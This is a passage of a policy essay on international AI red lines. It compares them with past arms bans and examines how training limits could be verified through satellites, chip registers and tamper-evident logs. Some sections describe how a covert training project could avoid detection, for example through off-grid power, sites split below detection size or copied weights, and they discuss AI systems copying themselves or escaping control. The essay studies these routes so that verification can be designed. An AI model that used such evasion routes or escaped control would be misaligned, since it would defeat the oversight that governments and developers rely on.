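The view that nobody wanted the banned thing explains the balloon ban almost completely. States obeyed the ban while bombing from the air was impractical and dropped it when airships improved. The same view explains FOBS fairly well, since the Soviet Union did what the treaty still allowed and gave up the missile after its advantages had shrunk.

This explanation less obviously applies to Russia. If Sputnik-S has been ready for several years, Russia wanted the weapon enough to build it but has still not put it in orbit. The treaty or the prospect of angering China may have held Russia back. Russia may also see no use for the satellite before a crisis, or the satellite may not work.

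Detecting a breach mattered less in these cases than deciding how to respond. The United States saw the FOBS tests and chose to excuse them. It has apparently watched Russia's current programme for years, and exposing the programme has not persuaded Russia to admit to the weapon or give it up. The exposure may still have delayed a launch, because Russia could no longer expect to surprise anyone.

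Professional policing played no visible part in these cases. Engineers built the airships and the FOBS missiles for their governments, and none is publicly known to have refused to work on a Russian nuclear satellite. An insider may have told Western intelligence about the satellite, but outsiders can't know.

### What a launch would prove

A launch alone would not prove a breach. Russia could put up a satellite that fits the description of Sputnik-S but carries only an instrument or a dummy warhead, and a test without a nuclear weapon would be lawful for the first of the reasons McNamara gave in 1967. Governments would need evidence of what was on board. If they had evidence of a nuclear weapon, the ban would have failed against a state that had come to want the weapon, but inspectors might not have saved it, since Russia might have refused them or left the treaty.

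If no launch comes, there will be several possible explanations. The warnings gave a period of 60 days from early November, which runs into January 2027. Space launches are often delayed. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 40 percent chance that Russia meant to launch in that period, and a 50 percent chance that such a plan would run late. If the period passed without a launch, there would still be a 25 percent chance that Russia had meant to launch. The warnings may also have made Russia reconsider, in which case an accurate report would look like a false alarm.

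## Which AI red lines would states want to cross?

The older bans held best when states had little to gain by breaking them, whether or not anyone could have detected a breach. Proposed AI red lines, meaning AI behaviours or uses that an agreement would forbid outright, vary widely in how much a state would gain by crossing them. Some would forbid things that no government seems to want, while others would limit a technology that the leading powers are racing to build.

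### Three views on how to begin

The best-known proposal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which a coalition of nonprofits launched at the United Nations in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026. The organisers say any treaty should include a list of prohibitions, checks that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee them. They suggest the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, as a model.

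The organisers think such lines are feasible because they represent the "lowest common denominator" among states. That could also be a weakness, since states may agree only to what they would have done anyway. The precedents they cite include the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly broke, and the UN declaration on cloning, which is not binding. These examples show that rivals can agree on a text, but complying with it is harder.

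*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website that supports the campaign, would require developers to prove before deployment that a system will not cross a line. Operators of nuclear power plants already have to prove that accidents are extremely unlikely. The post concedes that developers of today's language models probably could not provide such proof. A government that enforced the rule strictly would therefore have to keep many current products off the market, which would make the agreement far deeper than a ban on some future machine.

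Others would declare a principle first and work out the checks later. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, called human control of nuclear weapons "a good place to start". The ICRC's moral case against machines that decide to kill doesn't depend on anyone's ability to inspect them. Price's history of poison gas gives this approach some support, because a promise that states gave up little to make in 1899 later made gas harder to use. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the current US-Chinese talks are best judged as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to go to war by accident, rather than as arms control.

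A third group doubts that rivals will hold back at all. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that aims to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he praised an agreement with China to keep humans involved in military decisions, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". So even people who expect a race may accept a red line if they think it won't slow them down.

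### Authority over nuclear launch

Few states have much to gain from letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. The state most likely to want this is one that fears a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. The Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system for this purpose in the 1980s, but the one it built, Perimeter, left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker. A state can also preserve its ability to retaliate by hiding missiles in submarines or authorizing commanders in advance to launch them. A secret automatic system would not deter an attack, because the enemy would not know it existed. The first state to build one would gain almost no advantage, since its rival's missiles would be as destructive as before.

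On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the statement did not arise from any concern that either country was about to hand over control, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The pledge is a clear example of what Downs and colleagues describe, states promising what they already meant to do. A month earlier, a Biden administration memo had prohibited the use of AI to get around American launch procedures, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*. China had resisted making a public declaration, but it had also resisted nuclear arms talks in general, so its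 reluctance is weak evidence that it wanted automatic launch.

The statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system may still warn of an attack, choose targets and recommend a response. A president who has ten minutes to accept or reject a machine's advice would still count as a human in control. Armed forces have more reason to want these uses than to let AI make the decision, because these uses save time and still leave the decision to a person.

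China and the United States widened the principle in 2026 but made it vaguer. After Xi visited Washington in September, China's official account said that AI "must be kept under human control", while the American account announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan notes that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

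Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which is a much narrower rule. The first rule would bar a drone from choosing to shoot a single soldier without a person's involvement, while the second would probably allow it if a person had ordered the wider operation.

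Nobody can settle the difference by consulting the text, because the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). China's account repeated only the general principle of human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. ENMOD's negotiators, by contrast, wrote down how large an area "widespread" meant.

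### Weapons that select people

Armies have much stronger reasons to want weapons that select and attack people without an operator. Jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that needs no link can keep flying and attack. A few soldiers could also launch hundreds of drones at once if each one didn't need a pilot. Lawful substitutes would include remotely piloted drones, systems in which a person approves each target, and autonomous weapons that attack only missiles or vehicles. Remote control is a good substitute until the link fails, which is when an army would most want autonomy. Russia and Ukraine have tried to avoid jamming by controlling drones through fibre-optic cables, but these drones can fly only as far as the cable reaches.

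Any lead in autonomous weapons would probably be short. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which wants binding rules, says that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some of them. But a few months' advantage could still matter a lot to an army at war. The prospect that everyone would soon have blinding lasers made a ban on them more attractive. With autonomous drones, the same prospect can make an army hurry to get its own, because they may be useful for shooting down other drones.

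A ban on autonomous weapons would still be preemptive, but barely. Activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts but are not yet widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN attributes 80 percent of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones, but people still control those drones remotely.

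The CCW, which produced the blinding laser ban in 1995, held its seventh review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted one within a year. But any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day, and the United States proposed five years of discussion about optional guidelines.

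By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around every operative part of the proposal to mark it as disputed. They had also added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, supporters of a treaty offered to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 both were gone from the text. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, so any party can still block binding rules.

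Løvold, who writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might have fallen short. The United States changed its mind about blinding lasers shortly before the 1995 conference, and it could change its mind about autonomous weapons too. But few of its senior officers had thought the lasers useful, whereas ABC News reports that Russia and the United States now want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons.

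China has found another way to avoid a promise that would constrain it. It has said it supports a ban, but its definition of an autonomous weapon covers only systems that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off once they are released. Breaking Defense points out that this excludes the vast majority of autonomous systems that any military might want. States could comply with a treaty that used this definition without changing their military plans. The superpowers similarly wrote ENMOD to exclude small storms.

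### Systems that copy themselves

The Global Call's organisers list several examples of red lines, including a ban on AI systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Senior Chinese and American scientists have jointly supported such a ban. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* suggests that it is easier to define than a ban on seeking power. It can be unclear whether a system that obtains more computing power to finish a task is seeking power, but a system that installs itself on someone else's server has plainly copied itself.

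Hardly any legitimate developer wants uncontrolled copies of its model. A company that needs a thousand copies can start them itself, charge for their work and shut them down. This lawful substitute is close to perfect, so developers have little reason to break a ban. Criminals and military hackers, however, might want a program that keeps spreading after defenders have cut its link to its makers. Their advantage might last only until defenders adapted, and the program could spread to the attackers' own side. In 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that the United States and Britain attributed to Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia.

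The proposed wording also contains two restrictions that would require much larger sacrifices. One would require human authorisation for systems to improve themselves. AI companies badly want to automate their own research, because an AI system that does research faster could help build a better system. The rule would hinder them little, and achieve little, if a manager could authorise a thousand changes without understanding them. Requiring a person to understand each change would take away much of the speed the companies want.

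A ban on AI systems "capable" of copying themselves would also be hard for states to accept. An agent that can rent servers, move files and start programs already has many of the skills it would need to copy itself, and customers pay for those skills. States could therefore easily accept a ban on self-copying, but banning the ability to do it might rule out some of the most useful products.

An AI system could also cross this line without anyone wanting it to, so a low incentive to defect is not enough to prevent a breach. No state can put a nuclear weapon in orbit by accident, but a company might release a system that copies itself against the company's wishes. Preventing this requires careful testing, which developers are tempted to cut back to save time and money.

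### Training systems that nobody may control

The hardest red line to maintain would be a ban on training AI systems that their makers may be unable to control. Whoever first builds a very capable system could gain an advantage in science, business, hacking and war. The lawful alternatives are to train a weaker system, keep using existing ones, or wait until researchers understand the risks better, but these are all poor substitutes if the goal is to have the most capable system.

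Nobody knows how much a state would gain from a brief lead in AI. If rivals can copy an advance within months, the leader may gain only some sales and a temporary military advantage. But if the new system can speed up work on its successors, even a lead of a few months might keep growing. States did not face this uncertainty over blinding lasers, because nobody thought the first army to have them would stay ahead for good.

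Supporters of a ban can argue that it would enforce itself, because a system that escapes control would harm its maker too. The Global Call's organisers describe cooperation against such threats as "the most rational form of national self-interest". If everyone believed that a system would destroy its owner, inspections would be unnecessary.

The argument depends on how likely the maker thinks the loss of control is. Suppose that a controlled system would be worth 20 to its maker and that losing control would cost the maker 100. These numbers, like those in the earlier examples, are invented. If q is the maker's estimate of the chance of losing control, its gain from breaking the ban is

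g = (1 − q) × 20 − q × 100

A maker who puts the risk at 30 percent has a g of −16 and will leave the system alone, while one who puts it at 5 percent has a g of 14 and is tempted to go ahead. A maker who valued the lead at 80 instead of 20 would have a g of 8 even at a risk of 40 percent, and would want to go ahead.

A ban that relied on fear alone would therefore hold only if every party that could build the system were afraid enough not to. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the risk is acceptable, the chance that at least one does so is about 65 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. Governments can also easily misjudge what a rival thinks, as American officials did over germ weapons.

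Two states that both fear the danger may still end up racing. Suppose each believes that any one system has a 20 percent chance of escaping control, in which case both states would lose 100. If no system escapes, the state that wins the race gains 20 and the other loses 30. A state that trains alone has an expected loss of 4, so it would rather abstain if its rival does. If its rival trains, however, abstaining has an expected loss of 44. Joining the race has an expected loss of about 39, even though it raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 36 percent, because the state then has an even chance of winning if both systems stay under control. Checks would be valuable even if neither state wanted to cheat, because each would join the race only if it suspected the other.

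Daley considers a more modest deal in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He thinks both might want this if they expect development to continue, doubt that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly, and fear the consequences of having to respond to a surprise. A leading state that expects a lasting advantage has no such reason, because monitoring would only warn its rival. Daley adds that some Cold War agreements rested on rough equality and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly might lack that basis for restraint.

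Some American officials sound like Daley's confident leader. In his November interview, Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own AI chips, and the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips that same week. But to be sure of gaining from a breach, a leader must believe both that its lead will last and that it can control what it builds. The argument about shared danger applies only to the second belief, which a leader could hold even if every rival thought it was wrong.

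Strong evidence that advanced systems escape control could therefore do more for such a ban than better treaty language, if rivals believed it. They might see a warning from the leading state as a trick to slow them down, much as Soviet biologists doubted Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons.

### Companies as defectors

Treaties bind states, but companies build most of the leading AI systems, and their incentives differ from those of states. A company keeps much of the profit from a lead but might pay for only part of the damage from an accident, since it can lose no more than everything it owns. But a government can license, audit and fine a company in ways no international body can with a great power. The Global Call's organisers rely on this when they propose that national regulators enforce the red lines. They also want a treaty to stop companies from moving to more permissive countries,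 as some embryo-editing companies have considered doing.

This plan fails if a government wants its companies to cross the line, because the government can make a company lose more by keeping its promise than by breaking it. Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The department later designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Another federal court had found that a parallel designation was illegal retaliation.

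At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the leading AI developers also pledged to define risks they would treat as intolerable. OpenAI says in its safety framework that it will halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. But each company sets its own thresholds and largely decides for itself whether it has reached them.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.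 A company gives up less by withholding a model than by not training it, because it can still learn from the model and may use it internally.

Anthropic gave up somewhat more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its smaller-scale research continued. Amodei opposes a general pause but wants a law letting the government block risky training at any company. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that slows down alone loses time while its rivals keep working, so even a worried company has a reason to wait for a rule that binds the others.

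## What outsiders can see of AI development

Unlike an atmospheric nuclear test, training an AI model takes place inside a building and gives off little except heat. Outsiders can look for the building, its power supply, its chips and its staff, but most of these signs do not show what the chips are calculating.

National technical means are therefore most useful for enforcing a limit on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. A state would look for every site in a rival's territory with enough chips to exceed the limit, then try to learn what was happening inside. Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that as the limit gets lower, the search for sites will fail before other parts of enforcement do, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

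### The largest data centres

Nobody could hide the biggest AI data centers, and their owners rarely try. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest in November was the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts (MW), more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Colossus 2 in Memphis was second with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third with 824 MW. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

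Epoch AI, an independent research institute with no spies or secret satellites, finds data center sites through company announcements and news reports, then studies building permits and satellite images. It often estimates a site's power from the visible cooling equipment. It expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time, which would put New Carlisle between roughly 740 and 1,450 MW. Such large sites take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to bring into operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). A rival therefore has plenty of time to notice one, as it did with a battleship in an open yard.

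But the sites Epoch has identified hold only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, by Koopmanschap and Barten's count. Epoch mainly looks for sites that will reach 100 MW and acknowledges that smaller ones are harder to find and may together use a lot of power.

### Heat and electricity

Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes it often reveals a data centre. A site of about 10 MW needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 0.1 MW site fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

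Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. Their evidence includes a test of a computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. They admit that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Electricity records could help identify data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most businesses. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records. It could look for power lines instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) points out that even public satellite images show the lines serving aluminium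 smelters, which need about as much power as a large data centre.

A determined state could avoid the grid. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, as Scher and Thiergart (2025) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The AI Futures Project has imagined a covert Chinese programme beneath a hydroelectric dam, which could supply both power and cold water.

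### How much power a forbidden run would need

Whether outsiders could notice a breach depends on the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals to ban training above a fixed number of operations. Two set the limit at 10^27, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24.

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and a developer gets 40 percent of that speed in practice. A run of 10^27 operations in 100 days then needs

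10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 chips

A run of 10^27 operations needs about 290,000 chips, which draw about 400 MW at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment. A run of 10^25 operations needs a hundredth as much, or 2,900 chips and 4 MW.

Newer chips do the same work with much less electricity. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. Over four years that is a factor of about 6.6, which cuts the power needed for the larger run to roughly 60 MW. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) gives a similar result. Google's Omaha site now has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 MW. Epoch projects that it will reach 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW in 2028, so each added H100-equivalent would need only about 0.22 kW. A state that could not buy the newest chips would need more power.

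| Run lasting 100 days | H100-equivalents | Power with H100s | Power with the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 MW | 65 MW |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 MW | 0.65 MW |

Outsiders would probably notice a site big enough for the larger run, even with the newest chips, unless its owner tried to hide it. But 65 MW is already below the size at which Epoch's coverage is good, and a violator could use less power by training for longer. Spread over a year, the larger run would need about 80,000 H100-equivalents and 18 MW. Outsiders would probably miss a site for the smaller run with either kind of chip.

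Koopmanschap and Barten assume that 10,000 H100-equivalents use 10 MW, which is about right for the H100 itself. But satellites detect cooling equipment rather than chips, and a 10 MW building with the newest chips could hold about 45,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days.

### Chips, money and people

Chips are easiest to track when they are made. One company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

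A government can miss a lot of chip smuggling even when it is trying to control sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the computing power in China. Even the lowest estimate would be enough for the 10^27 run if one buyer had all the chips in one place. Much of the evidence came from indictments and investigative reporting, so some of the trade was visible to outsiders, but they learned of it too late to stop those shipments.

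Large purchases also leave financial records. Based on Epoch's cost estimates for Omaha, 290,000 H100-equivalents would cost roughly $2.5 billion with the newest chips and $13 billion with the site's current mix of chips. A company would struggle to hide such spending from its banks and auditors, though a government could pay from a secret budget. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* proposes combining many weak signals, such as building permits, requests for grid connections, job advertisements and water use, much as banks do to detect money laundering. Most of the databases it lists are American, so the method would reveal more about the United States than about China.

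Spies, intercepted messages and insiders could reveal what the chips are doing, which satellites cannot. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can quantify how likely these sources are to succeed. The Soviet germ weapons programme gives reason for both hope and doubt, because a single defector revealed what satellites had missed, but only fourteen years after the ban on such weapons took effect.

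### How long a secret project could last

The most detailed public estimates cover how large a secret project could be more than how long it could stay secret. They come from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal for a deal under which the United States and China would audit each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. A state that hid the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, though this is not a forecast that the project would stay hidden that long.

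Plan A's supplement, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could end up with 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later. The group says its members had different intuitions about this and that substantial uncertainty remains.

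On the assumptions used above, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could finish the 10^27 run in 19 days. The group still expects such a project to take a long time to reach a decisive lead, because the legal projects would have around a hundred times as much computing power. Wiesner reasoned similarly about orbital bombs in 1963, saying that only a large number would matter. This reasoning suits a deal meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead, but not a ban on systems that might escape control, because a single hidden run could produce one.

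Detection also has to come in time. If intelligence agencies had a 30 percent chance each year of discovering a secret site, the site would have about an even chance of staying hidden for two years, long enough for seven 100-day training runs. A rival that discovers the site after training has begun may have only weeks to respond.

### Why the visible part is shrinking

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer calculations. Suppose they cut the compute needed to a third each year, while chips keep improving to deliver 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year. The power needed to match the 10^27 run would fall from 65 MW to about 14 MW after one year and 3 MW after two. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and within two years they would have to find sites that satellites cannot reliably detect. Plan A predicts that deals that do not depend on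 trust will become impossible once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous system.

The most advanced projects may remain visible for longer. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders can therefore check a promise not to build beyond the current frontier more easily than a promise never to reach some fixed level of ability. The second promise gets harder to check every year, even if nobody hides anything.

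### What satellites cannot show

A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. It may do both at once, since companies can divide a site among many users. Even a perfect estimate of its power would not show whether its owner was breaking a limit on training.

A copied model is even harder to detect. Training produces a file of numbers called weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Someone who steals or buys the file doesn't need to repeat the training run, so there is no large site to find.

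Developers can also divide training among several sites. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that Google DeepMind researchers had found a way to do this with about a hundredth of the usual communication between sites. Ten 6.5 MW sites could share the run that needs 65 MW, and each would be smaller than satellites can reliably detect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, argues in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that a combination of methods would still make such a scheme very unlikely to stay secret. Its argument assumes that governments have already agreed to a halt and are working together to control chips. Using more sites means more purchases and more people who know, but a government watching from outside would have much less information than those governments would.

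Changing a model after its main training run takes far less equipment than the run itself. Scher and colleagues propose forbidding the use of more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. About 29 H100s could do that much in 100 days while drawing roughly 40 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can easily supply. Use of a finished model may leave no physical sign until it causes harm.

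### When military and civilian uses look alike

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe published a more general argument against AI arms control in 2023. They judged 24 weapons technologies by how easily observers can tell military uses from civilian ones and by how widely armies and the economy use them. The second matters because inspectors who examine a widely used technology can learn about much besides compliance with the treaty.

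A uranium enrichment plant can serve power stations or bombs, and outsiders cannot tell which from its appearance. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so states could let inspectors in without exposing the rest of their armed forces. Warships, by contrast, have many uses but look unlike cargo ships, and rivals limited them without inspections. When a technology's uses look alike and are widespread, outside observation is not enough and inspections reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone". In talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, for example, the Soviet Union kept asking to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The United States refused, and struggled to find a way to prove the shuttle harmless.

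They place AI in the dead zone and expect attempts to control it to fail. Their theory fits the anti-satellite talks better than it fits some of the bans without inspectors. They count laser weapons among the technologies that states could monitor with their own intelligence, and they treat orbital weapons before 1970 as easy to tell apart from other satellites. But outsiders could not detect a blinding laser or a single warhead in orbit. Low demand explains these two bans better than visibility does.

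The theory fits rules about military AI well, since the same model may help a bank write software and an army choose targets. It fits a limit on training compute less well, because such a limit would apply to civilian and military runs alike, so nobody would need to know what a run was for. However, the limit would also stop civilian work. The theory's concern about inspections still applies, because a large data centre may hold trade secrets, customers' data and military projects.

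Vaynman and Volpe's study also excluded technologies that only support weapons, such as microprocessors and communications. AI often plays that role, so their prediction goes somewhat beyond the cases they tested. They suggest that states should limit behaviour instead of capabilities where inspections are impossible, but concede that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

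### Which red lines outsiders could check

| Red line | What outsiders might see | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | Software and procedures in command posts |
| Weapons that select people | Drones in use, wreckage, attacks that continue despite jamming | Whether a person approved each target |
| Systems that copy themselves | Copies spreading to other people's computers | Experiments on a closed network |
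| Training above 10^27 operations | Large sites, power lines, chip purchases | What the chips are doing |
| Training above 10^25 operations | Possibly chip purchases | The site and the run |

Poor visibility matters least for nuclear launch, because states have little to gain from handing the decision to a machine. It matters much more for autonomous weapons, which armies want. A software update could remove the need for human approval without changing a drone's appearance. Investigators who recovered a drone might find software that allowed it to choose targets, but its owner could reply that a soldier had approved the target in this case.

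The ban on self-copying is the clearest case where watching behaviour could work. Defenders who found the same program on thousands of machines would know that something had copied it. They might not know who released it or whether the release was deliberate, and by then the copies might be hard to remove.

### What cooperation would add

States that wanted to check more than the largest sites would have to cooperate. One common proposal is a chip register, in which inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre and later check that it was still there. Few companies make the chips, their memory or the machines that print them, so inspectors would have a manageable number of factories to watch. For chips already sold, the register would depend on owners' declarations and old sales records.

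A register shows where chips are but not what they do. To check that, a data centre could keep tamper-evident logs, which its owner cannot later alter without leaving a trace. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes one design. Simple optical splitters would copy the traffic on the fibres entering and leaving a group of AI computers. The system would store a hash of the traffic, a short code that would no longer match if the data were changed, so an inspector could later check whether the owner had presented the original data. A separate device would block hidden messages in the timing of signals. The aim is to stop anyone from secretly sending out the results of undeclared work over the monitored connections. The design needs no processor that both sides would have to trust. A small team of engineers could probably build a demonstration in a few months.

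Inspectors could also rerun part of a declared training job and compare the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests borrowing a method from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare nuclear plants with their declared designs. The same check of a data center might reveal a hidden room full of chips. If the logs and the register didn't match, inspectors could ask for managed access, a visit under rules that let them answer a specific question while the owner covers unrelated secrets.

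The cost looks modest compared with what companies spend on AI. Plan A estimates that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Nobody has yet built such a system at that scale.

### Whether the checks reveal too much

Baker (2023) argues in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that preparation could make the secrecy problem manageable. Nearly all states have told international inspectors where their civilian nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear bases. If engineers can develop ways to inspect chips without exposing private data, AI companies might have no more to fear from inspectors than nuclear states did. Baker finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known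 major failures. But an earlier IAEA system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to find secret ones, and a chip register could fail in the same way.

Daley is more worried. He applies Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspectors learning too much, and adds that better AI would make the problem worse because a rival could use it to infer more from the same logs. If engineers removed detail from the logs to protect the owner, they would leave more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the deal could use to demand more intrusive checks.

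Baker's precedents are encouraging, but nuclear plants have far fewer uses than data centres. Hashes and managed access are meant to address this difference, but nobody has tested them between rival states. Disclosing locations can also be dangerous. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes how Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. Declaring giant sites would reveal little because they are already on public maps, but a small military site would lose the protection of secrecy.

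Panda and McKeon warned in September 2026 that good technical methods might not be enough. Technological limits have held back nuclear verification, but Panda and McKeon judge that the main obstacles have been political, both within and between countries, and expect the same for AI. They also caution against treating the IAEA, which monitors civilian programmes, as a model for every AI agreement. When two rivals limit their own weapons, each has to satisfy itself that the other is complying, and they must negotiate the procedures themselves.

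Panda and McKeon still want the technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, and they propose an exchange between verification experts. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they visited each other's nuclear test sites and measured underground explosions together. In 1974, their governments had signed a treaty limiting the size of such explosions, but they had disagreed for years about how to verify it. The treaty took effect in 1990.

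## Could AI researchers police a ban?

A satellite cannot show what a data centre's chips are calculating, but some of the people who work there know. If enough of them refused forbidden work or reported it, a ban on dangerous AI systems could rely less on inspectors. Biology gives only limited reason to expect this, since dozens of people knew or suspected what He Jiankui was doing and apparently none of them alerted a regulator.

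### Scarce skills and public warnings

Few people can train the strongest models, and they often move between companies. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and several other rivals. People who change jobs know something about their previous employer's plans, so a company would struggle to hide a large forbidden project from the rest of the field. Rotblat's register of specialists would also be easier to keep for a field this small than for all the world's physicists.

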